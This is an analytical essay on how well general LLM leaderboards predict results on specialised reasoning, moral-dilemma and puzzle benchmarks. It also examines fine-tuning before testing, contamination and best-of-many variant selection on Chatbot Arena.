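The results by model help explain the 0.09. Averaged over the test's seven layouts, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B came first with 49%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%, the open-weight GLM 4.6V 36% and GPT-5 28%. Random guessing would earn 12.5%, and people average 81%. On the hard text version of the token search, however, the three open-weight models took the bottom three places, with scores between 0.54 and 0.76, while every closed model scored at least 0.81. Someone using general benchmarks to choose a model for visual puzzles could easily have overlooked Qwen3-VL-235B, the best of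 the ten at that task.

The image matrices did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual rules. But this figure is based on six closed models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while the others all scored below 10%. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.65. Both tests plausibly measure the same visual ability, but six models are far too few to establish this.

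The other two tests correlated only weakly, even with benchmarks chosen to make similar demands. The hard text version of the token search had a correlation of 0.43 with a test of answering questions about a long passage fed to the model one word at a time. Card sorting had a correlation of 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks. Neither correlation is statistically significant with ten models.

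Perfect scores and random variation between runs limit how well any leaderboard could predict these results. Nine of the ten models had a perfect score on the easy text version of the token search, so it barely separates them. On the easy image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have placed it near the top or near the bottom.

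Settings also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast were tested on the matrices with reasoning switched off, because otherwise they used up their output limit. Among four models tested with and without reasoning, switching it off improved accuracy on the multiple-choice text version. A general leaderboard may use quite different settings for the same model.

### Moral dilemmas

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, makes the clearest claim that a specialised test departs from general rankings. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to act. Because no decision is correct, 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for judging responses to each dilemma, such as whether the response considers patients who will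 rely on a counselling system.

Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. A response earns credit for meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the total weight it earns. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judges whether a response meets each criterion. Its judgments matched those of experts about as well as the experts' judgments matched each other, so the judging seems reasonable.

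*MOREBENCH* tested 14 models, six of them open-weight, on 500 of its moral dilemmas. Its main results grade the thinking trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. It compared these scores with user preference on the Arena and with results on Humanity's Last Exam, the AIME mathematics contest and the programming test LiveCodeBench, and found correlations (Pearson's r) between −0.245 and 0.216. The paper concludes that neither user preference nor ability in mathematics, code and general reasoning can predict moral reasoning in the traces.

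Fourteen models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlation of 0.216 has a confidence interval of −0.36 to 0.67, so the leaderboard could be either a fairly useful predictor or a useless one. The data are evidence against a correlation as high as 0.8 or 0.9.

All 14 are also reasoning models from around 2025, and the group includes none of the much weaker models that raised the correlation for conditional logic. If the true correlation across a full range of models were 0.70, and these 14 covered a third of that range, the narrower range alone would reduce the expected correlation to 0.31.

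#### What the traces measure

A more basic problem is that *MOREBENCH* graded the actual text of open-weight models' reasoning traces, while developers of closed models tend to release only summaries. The paper acknowledges that the two are not strictly comparable, but regards the summaries as the best alternative available.

The published scores suggest that this matters a lot. The researchers also graded the models' final answers to the same dilemmas, using the same criteria. One would expect a model that reasons well in its trace to do well in its answer too, but across all 14 models the two scores correlated at only 0.21. Splitting the models changes the picture:

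- For the six open-weight models, the correlation is 0.79.
- For the eight closed models, it is −0.13.

The correlation of 0.79 is based on only six models and is not established, since its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.98. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if the summaries leave out much of the closed models' reasoning, and a leaderboard should not be expected to predict how thoroughly a company summarises its model's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its trace, the lowest of all 14 models, but ranked fifth on its final answers, with 74.3.

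The final answers are therefore a fairer basis for comparison. Their correlations with the four general measures were somewhat higher, from −0.115 to 0.429. The upper figure has an interval of −0.13 to 0.78. Apart from two Claude models, every model scored between 69.9 and 77.6, so small differences in style could reorder most of the list.

#### Correcting for length

Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion. The rank correlation between trace length and score was only 0.39 across all 14 models, but 0.69 without Google's three models, whose summaries scored low relative to their length. *MOREBENCH* also suggests that smaller models may write out steps that larger ones take without writing them down. This could explain why the traces of Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than those of its 235-billion-parameter model.

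The researchers anticipated this objection and calculated a second score:

length-corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters

Correlations with the leaderboards ranged from −0.245 to 0.216 across both the original and length-corrected scores, so correcting for length did not reveal a hidden link. This is a fair answer to the objection that wordiness alone caused the weak correlations. But the correction is much too strong, because it assumes that doubling the length of a response doubles its score, and the real effect is far smaller. For example, it reduces a 2,000-character response's score from 60 to 30, but a 4,000-character response's score from 90 to 22.5.

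As a result, the corrected score mostly rewards brevity. The six models with the shortest traces took the top six places, in order of length. For final answers, the rank correlation between brevity and the corrected score is 0.99, so the quality of the reasoning hardly affects the ranking. A better method would estimate how much length usually adds to a score and remove only that, much as Arena adjusts for style.

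Differences between larger and smaller models also depend on whether the reasoning trace or the final answer is graded. On final answers, the larger Qwen3 model leads the smaller one by 77.6 to 75.4, and Claude Opus 4.1 leads the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by 65.5 to 63.4. An appendix to the paper describes the smaller model as ahead in both families, but its table of scores contradicts this. The gpt-oss family is the only one in which the smaller model leads on both traces and answers.

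The study gives good reason to doubt that a leaderboard strongly predicts moral reasoning, but not to conclude that the two are unrelated. The most useful follow-up would be to limit the length of answers and grade the final answers of several dozen open-weight models, from weak to strong.

### Puzzles on open-weight models only

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on four kinds of puzzle. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems. In ProofWriter, the model decides what follows from a set of facts and rules. In ZebraLogic, it fills in a grid from clues. CogniLoad puzzles describe several people and then up to 250 changes to them. For example, everyone wearing green socks might switch to a different kind of music. The model then answers a question about one person after the last change.

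The study compares these tests with each other, not with a leaderboard. For accuracy, Spearman's ρ ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across the six pairs of tests, with a median of 0.34. At a ρ of 0.34, two tests put only about 62% of model pairs in the same order.

The type of puzzle poorly predicts which tests agree. ProofWriter and ZebraLogic both test logic, but their ρ was only 0.29. The highest ρ, 0.78, was between ZebraLogic and GSM8K, which tests arithmetic. It was also the only clearly substantial one, with a bootstrap interval of 0.57 to 0.92. The intervals for four of the other five pairs include zero.

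The six correlations are enough to work out how well a small leaderboard would do. If one ranks the models by their mean rank on three of the tests, the correlation with their ranks on the fourth is:

- 0.75 for GSM8K
- 0.61 for ZebraLogic
- 0.53 for CogniLoad
- 0.36 for ProofWriter

Even an average of only reasoning puzzles would therefore predict ProofWriter scores only weakly. A leaderboard with many more tests should predict them better, as long as some of those tests resemble ProofWriter.

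These correlations are lower than the average of 0.64 that Kearns found between subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, although all the models in both studies are open-weight. Reasoning models may have more uneven abilities, but it is too early to say because the intervals are very wide and most include 0.64.

Limits on output length also affected the results. The researchers allowed each model 32,768 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, for the question and answer together. A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters reached this limit on 86% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. Phi-4-reasoning-plus finished only 79% of its CogniLoad puzzles and got 46% right overall. It solved 58% of those it finished, which would have matched the best of the models the researchers ran locally. The ranking might be different if models were allowed longer outputs.

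Kaiser and colleagues found that model rankings were more consistent across tests when based on efficiency, measured as correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens, than when based on accuracy. The median ρ for efficiency was 0.64, and efficiency had the higher correlation in five of the six pairs of tests. A buyer with limited computing power may therefore learn more from another test's efficiency ranking than from its accuracy ranking, though 14 models are again too few for fine distinctions.

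### Why some tests follow and others don't

The table puts the results side by side.

| Test | Models (open-weight) | Compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional and modal logic | 29 (some) | Arena, MMLU, GSM8K | Described as high | Not given |
| NeuroCognition, overall | 10 (3) | Average of 11 benchmarks | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Detective cases | At most 22 (4) | Arena | 0.70 | At best 0.39 to 0.87 |
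| Detective cases | At most 22 (4) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.65 | At best 0.31 to 0.84 |
| Moral reasoning, final answers | 14 (6) | Arena and three benchmarks | −0.12 to 0.43 | −0.61 to 0.44 for the lowest, −0.13 to 0.78 for the highest |
| Moral reasoning, traces | 14 (6) | Arena and three benchmarks | −0.25 to 0.22 | −0.69 to 0.33 for the lowest, −0.36 to 0.67 for the highest |
| NeuroCognition, image matrices | 10 (3) | Average of 11 benchmarks | 0.09 | −0.57 to 0.68 |
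| Four kinds of puzzle | 14 (14) | Each other | 0.29 to 0.78, median 0.34 | −0.30 to 0.76 for the lowest, 0.57 to 0.92 for the highest |

A wide spread of model strength probably explains part of the pattern. The studies of conditional logic and detective cases included models as weak as Mistral 7B, while the study of moral reasoning did not. But spread can't explain all of it, because the same ten models produced both the 0.86 and the 0.09 in NeuroCognition. The puzzle study also found mostly weak correlations, even though its 14 models covered a wide range of ability and included one with only 1.5 billion parameters.

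The way a test is scored also matters. The detective cases follow the Arena fairly well even though they, like the moral tests, use a rubric and a language model as the grader. Their rubric describes a known solution, so a long answer that names the wrong culprit earns little. The moral rubrics reward mentioning many relevant considerations, which leaves more room for length and style to affect the score. Having a definite right answer doesn't guarantee agreement, though, since the image matrices have one and don't follow the Arena well.

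The remaining explanation, which fits several of the results, is that developers trained for some of these skills and not others, as in Burnham's contingent world. Developers have worked hard on mathematics, code and the kinds of text question that most general benchmarks contain, but much less, as far as outsiders can tell, on moral dilemmas or visual matrices. Only one of the 11 benchmarks in the NeuroCognition comparison, MMMU-Pro, is built around images, which would help explain why the average did not reflect Qwen3-VL-235B's strength.

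As Burnham noted, outsiders can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model. ProofWriter doesn't fit this explanation well. It was published in 2021 and deduction is a common skill, yet its links were the weakest of the four puzzles. None of these studies controlled for how much each model was trained for the test.

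## Does uneven preparation for the test explain why rankings disagree?

Two models may reason equally well even though only one has had much practice at multiple-choice questions. That model will score higher on multiple-choice tests but gain little on puzzles with open answers, so the two kinds of test will rank the pair differently. Because the models' weights are open, researchers can fine-tune them all to give them the same practice before a test, and so check how much of the disagreement between rankings comes from uneven practice.

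### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practice "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about the tests during training. It differs from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions or answers get into the training data. A model trained on thousands of school arithmetic problems before it is tested on GSM8K has been trained on the test task, but it is contaminated only if some of those problems came from GSM8K's test set. Contamination is a fault even when it is accidental, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

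Developers prepare models for tests in several ways. Qwen 1.5's developers put instruction data into its initial training, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of training text and compared the results on benchmarks. This can prepare a model for a test even if no one writes practice questions.

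*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares ranking unevenly prepared models to choosing between a worse student who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not. Nobody can remove the preparation from a trained model, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same large set of practice material before testing it. This procedure is now known as train-before-test, while testing a model as released is called direct evaluation.

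### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 open-weight base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU's knowledge questions and GSM8K's arithmetic. They wanted to know whether models trained after November 2023 were better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation, so they fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point below which models do no better than chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal training computation.

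Newer models led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. To prepare every model for MMLU, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Both leads shrank to within half a point of zero. Older models gained a lot from this training and newer ones gained little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

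The researchers tested their method by deliberately giving copies of the older models an unfair advantage, training them on the practice material. These copies then outscored the unmodified originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. After both groups received the same further practice, the gap shrank to about 0.6 points on each test.

Newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to come mainly from the question format. ARC and HellaSwag usually give a model the question without listing the options, then take the option to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers asked the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised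 answers should have helped in either format, so contamination is a poor explanation for this pattern.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of worked problems probably teach some mathematics as well as the format of the test. A newer model that has already learned from such problems is better at school arithmetic as released, even if an older model could catch up.

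The adjustment moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking of 56, and by as many as 16. It also reduced the newer models' lead on five of the six benchmarks in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. (They left out the sixth, IFEval, because base models have not learned to follow instructions.)

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, in points | Lead after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
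| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The most interesting result for reasoning is on MuSR, where practice erased the newer models' lead even though the questions were not made for MuSR's long stories. So the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice rather than at following a story. But a lead of 1.5 points is small, and MuSR is a noisy test.

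The newer models' leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice material matched these tests poorly, since most practice questions had four options and those in MMLU-Pro have ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro's questions to four options, the adjusted lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Their explanation is plausible, but real improvement in the newer models could also explain part of the remaining leads.

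### Fine-tuning 61 models for 24 benchmarks

A lead for newer models doesn't by itself show why benchmarks rank models differently. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) directly tested whether uneven preparation explains the disagreement, using 61 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and included base and instruction-tuned versions.

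For each of 24 benchmarks, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on that benchmark's own training questions, which made 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained each copy on up to 50,000 examples, going through them five times, at three learning rates. They kept the version that did best on a separate validation set and scored it on the test questions. They then calculated Kendall's τ between the rankings for all 276 pairs of benchmarks, and did the same for the models as released.

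| | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean τ over all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mean τ between Natural Questions and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Mean τ between GSM8K and the others | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| τ within mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the largest component | 70% | 86% |

The two mean values of τ imply that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after it, so the share of pairs on which they disagree fell by half. In a plain-language summary of the study, Zhang (2026) calls the agreement before fine-tuning modest at best.

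Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Its τ with CommonsenseQA fell from 0.72 to 0.59, and its τ with the mathematics test MathQA fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues don't explain either drop, and two drops among so many pairs could easily be due to chance.

The result for mathematics comes from a single pair of benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, so it is weaker evidence than the overall mean. Even so, it is surprising that two mathematics tests ranked only about 78% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they agreed on 92%.

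Noise in the test scores can't explain the main result. When Zhang and colleagues counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, the mean τ-b still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, the mean τ rose from 0.51 to 0.80.

Putting five worked examples into the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised the mean τ from 0.52 to 0.61, a smaller effect than that of fine-tuning.

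The largest component's shares of 70% and 86% correspond to average correlations of about 0.69 and 0.85 if we treat the tests as equally correlated. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's score on this component rises with the computation used to train the model. That computation varies nearly 6,000-fold among the models whose training data have a published size. We should expect a dominant component across so wide a range, even if models of similar strength differ in more than one ability.

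The choice of benchmarks also favours agreement to some extent. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 and dropped five, including the logical reasoning test LogiQA, because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them after fine-tuning. They also dropped seven tests on which models must write out an answer, including bAbI (simple reasoning over short stories) and FLD (formal deduction), because such tests take a lot of computation and are too hard for the smallest models. Most of the 24 that remained are short multiple-choice tests of language, common sense or knowledge. GSM8K is the closest to a test of multi-step reasoning, and after fine-tuning it had the second-lowest average agreement with the others.

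### Models of similar size

Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation within groups of models of similar size. The last column below is calculated from their results using the formula for pairs.

| Parameters | τ, direct evaluation | τ, train-before-test | Pairs in the same order, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 | 69%, 83% |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 | 77%, 78% |
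| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 | 73%, 85% |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 | 67%, 71% |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 | 60%, 64% |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 | 58%, 72% |

After identical preparation, agreement between benchmarks rose in every group, but among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still ranked 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Uneven preparation seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement in that group. Zhang and colleagues had expected lower agreement within groups because of range restriction. Some groups contain only five models, so the figures for individual groups are rough.

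The Pythia family gives another reason for caution. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. None was better prepared for the tests than the others, so uneven preparation can't explain why fine-tuning raised their mean τ from 0.25 to 0.88, the largest increase of any family. A more likely reason is that most of the models were close to guessing before fine-tuning, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU and GSM8K, so their order was largely luck. Fine-tuning lifted them above the guessing rate and made the effect of size visible.

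The same must have happened to other weak models among the 61. The fall in disagreement from 24% to 12% therefore probably overstates the effect of uneven preparation, because part of the fall comes from making the tests usable for models that could not do them at all.

Yi's models have 6 or 9 billion parameters and were trained with similar amounts of computation. With little difference in size between them, their mean τ rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

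### Does fine-tuning create the agreement?

Fine-tuning might itself make the rankings agree. If some models learn faster from small amounts of practice, they would rise on every benchmark after fine-tuning, whatever their abilities were before. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text and requires no test questions or particular answer format. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025. Every model they studied dates from before 2025, so none could have trained on these texts. They left out the Gemma models because their software measured Gemma's perplexity unreliably.

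For base models, the ranking by perplexity before any fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning on an average of 89% of pairs (mean τ = 0.78), so most of the order existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the mean τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to instruction tuning itself, which tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text.

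*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) found no such link among much smaller models, with 16 million parameters each. Most of them learned from data that stayed spread over many separate computers. After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language tests that overlaps with Zhang and colleagues' list, models with clearly different perplexities had very similar scores, and ranking them by score did not give the same order as ranking them by perplexity. Cutting the fine-tuning data by up to 99.9% did not restore the link. It was strongest when the researchers trained only the final layer and left the rest of the model unchanged.

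The two findings are compatible. The small models all had 16 million parameters, and at that size a large set of practice questions may matter more than anything the models learned earlier. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal large differences between models, but it can also hide real differences between similar ones.

### What a model could do and what it does

Train-before-test ranks models by how well they perform after adaptation to a task, which Zhang and colleagues call their potential. On Natural Questions, which asks for short factual answers, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th of 61 models as released, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters, and 14th after fine-tuning. A model with 14 billion parameters is very unlikely to know fewer facts than that GPT-2 model, so its low initial rank probably reflects the way it answered.

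For a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents, 14th is the more useful rank. Someone who downloads the model and starts asking it questions meets the model that came 50th, although a better prompt might help. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend reporting potential alongside direct scores instead of replacing them. (The protocol would also give developers less reason to train for a particular benchmark.)

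This limits what we can conclude from the study about public leaderboards. Arena and the Intelligence Index both evaluate models as released, which is how most people use them. If a model ranks differently on a leaderboard and a logic test because its developer neglected logic puzzles, the difference is still useful to anyone who wants to use the released model for logic puzzles, regardless of what the model could have learned.

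The study also includes no large reasoning models. On 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the software only compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so the models wrote nothing. Fine-tuning a reasoning model to give such short answers could easily suppress the ability one wants to measure.

### Practice without a training set

Many reasoning benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data can greatly affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

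They propose using reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely in future:

1. Take one question with a known answer, let the model answer it many times, and reward the correct attempts. This teaches the model what kind of answer the test requires.
2. Let the model answer each test question 32 times, without the answer key. Treat its most common answer as correct and reward the attempts that match it.
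3. Test the model.

If 20 of the 32 attempts give the answer 18 and the rest give various other answers, those 20 earn the reward even if the right answer is 17. The method works because a model with some skill gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

Wang and Heckel tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Hunyuan, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. Spearman's ρ between the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91, which means the share of pairs of models ranked in the same order rose from about 70% to about 87%. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar rise for the same two benchmarks with ordinary fine-tuning. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it were similar both before and afterwards.

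Wang and Heckel checked whether models trained on test questions without the answers were relying on memorisation. They trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was almost the same on the half the models had never seen, so the models had not simply learned particular answers.

#### Base models and their reasoning variants

Various groups had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason better, and by the published scores their versions beat the base model by 27 percentage points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the fine-tuned versions the same reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model overtook several of the fine-tuned versions. Results on MATH500, OlympiadBench and the AIME contests showed the same pattern, but the DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions, which had learned from the written solutions of a stronger model,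 kept their lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect greater familiarity with the task. The second step of their method supports this, because rewarding the most common answer gives a model no outside information and mostly makes it more consistent in what it can already do.

But by then the base model had received much the same kind of training as some of its rivals. Equal scores afterwards could mean that the training taught nothing, or that a few hundred questions are enough to teach the same thing. These explanations are hard to separate, but under either one, someone choosing between the released models still faces a difference of 27 points.

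The published scores also came from other groups' tests, so the before-and-after comparison isn't exact. For one Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra practice should not lower a score, so different test conditions probably caused the fall. That fall accounts for less than a tenth of the narrowing of the gap between the two versions, and the base version's improvement accounts for the rest.

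Wang and Heckel limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what Kaiser and colleagues allowed in their puzzle study. The lower limit could hold back any version that had learned to reason at length, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill might have led by more with a higher one.

#### A test of medical diagnosis

Wang and Heckel also tried a specialised benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, that has no training questions. The model reads a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and picks one of four diagnoses. Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% as released, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 42.3% after the reinforcement learning. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters became about as accurate as human doctors.

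These gains changed how the models compared, so a ranking from direct evaluation would have been a poor guide for a hospital planning to adapt a model. The hospital would still need some correct answers to start with. When the researchers skipped the first step with a small Qwen model, it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its attempts earned the reward because they agreed, but its accuracy was 25%.

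The method is also faster than fine-tuning on a large practice set. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while fine-tuning took about 32 times as long.

Majority voting works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Wang and Heckel say it doesn't suit code, since two correct programs can look different. It doesn't suit moral dilemmas either, because good responses to them also differ. To find out whether uneven preparation explains the weak correlations on *MOREBENCH*, researchers would probably have to fine-tune every model on the same expert-written responses instead, then grade the models again.

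## How far do contamination and tuning for the leaderboard distort rank?

Public leaderboards test models after developers have prepared them however they liked. A high rank brings users and publicity, so developers have a reason to prepare for the leaderboard. A model can rank higher than its ability warrants for three reasons. The test questions may get into the model's training data, deliberately or by accident. The developer may test many variants and publish only the best score. The developer may also tune the model for the leaderboard's answer format or its voters' tastes.

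A higher score improves a model's rank only if its rivals gain less. If every model gains 5 points, the order stays the same, so evidence that scores are inflated doesn't by itself show that a ranking is wrong.

### What leaked questions do to a ranking

Suppose a model would normally answer a share s of a benchmark's questions correctly, and has memorised the answers to a random share k of them. Its score becomes

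s′ = s + k(1 − s)

If k is the same for every model, the order stays the same but the gaps shrink. With k = 0.2, models at 65% and 60% rise to 72% and 68%. If only the weaker model was trained on the questions, it overtakes the stronger one once k passes 0.05/0.40, or 0.125.

Averaging several benchmarks partly protects a ranking from contamination. A leak that adds 12 points on one of six benchmarks adds only 2 points to the average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares a multi-benchmark leaderboard to an election, with datasets as voters and models as candidates, and studies how many datasets a developer must train on to put a chosen model first. At 12 points per dataset, a model 5 points behind the leader on average would need to train on three of the six, while a model 1 point behind would need only one. Contamination is therefore most likely to change the order of models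 that are already close.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning brought a Llama model with 13 billion parameters up to about GPT-4's level on benchmarks such as MMLU. A dishonest developer could therefore make large gains, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

### Choosing the best of many variants

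Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased variants of their models, though it has no fixed list of questions to leak. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 including those on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. The conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then released one model, which ranked second. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the Arena.

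Publishing the best of N variants raises the expected rating for two reasons: some variants really are more popular with voters, and some are lucky. If both effects follow a normal distribution,

expected published rating = μ + c_N √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

Here μ is the variants' average true rating, σ_v is the spread of their true ratings and σ_e is the sampling error in each measured rating. The factor c_N is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Luck accounts for σ_e²/(σ_v² + σ_e²) of the gain.

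Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, an open-weight Cohere model, to see how much scores differ by chance. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, and with the published margins of error, identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from this noise.

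Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Noise alone would seldom produce a 38-point gap, but Singh and colleagues describe these as the most extreme scores the two versions obtained, so luck may have widened the gap.

The two sides disagree most about the effect of testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. More variants can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so the two figures must rest on different ones. By the formula above, the first requires a spread of about 65 points and the second about 27.

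Arena objected that the original simulation drew ratings from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes and using identical variants, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that real differences between variants are not a problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

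Arena's figure is the more convincing estimate of luck alone, but 11 points is more than the 7 that separated first and second place in November 2026. The argument about real differences is also less reassuring about reasoning. Suppose that popularity with voters and accuracy on logic puzzles have a correlation of r among a developer's variants. A variant 2 standard deviations above average in popularity would then be expected to be only 2r standard deviations above average in logic. If the variants differ mostly in tone and length, r could be close to zero, and choosing the one voters like best would raise the model's rank without improving its reasoning.

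Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, its policy had been public since March 2024, and it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. For developers that test more than 10 models in parallel, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release. The new votes would correct a score inflated by luck, but they would not remove the advantage of choosing the variant whose style voters prefer.

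### Access to voters' prompts

Developers can also tune a model for the Arena's voters if they know what those voters ask. A developer that serves its own model to the Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data from battles involving it.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google's received 19.2%. Their headline figure for open-weight models, 29.7%, excludes models whose developers also released their training data or code. Adding the 8.9% that went to these fully open models gives 38.6% for all models with downloadable weights. Arena's own figure was 40.9%, so the two figures differ little when they cover the same models.

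Arena said it shows the strongest models more often to give visitors a better experience, but this also gives the developers of those models more data for the next round of tuning. Old prompts are useful for tuning because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model on three data mixtures. They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each reply against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

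| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena pointed out that a fixed set of prompts with an automatic judge is not the Arena, so the experiment can't show how many places a model would gain there. It does show that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's results on similar prompts but not elsewhere. The effect of the extra data on deduction is unknown because MMLU hardly tests it.

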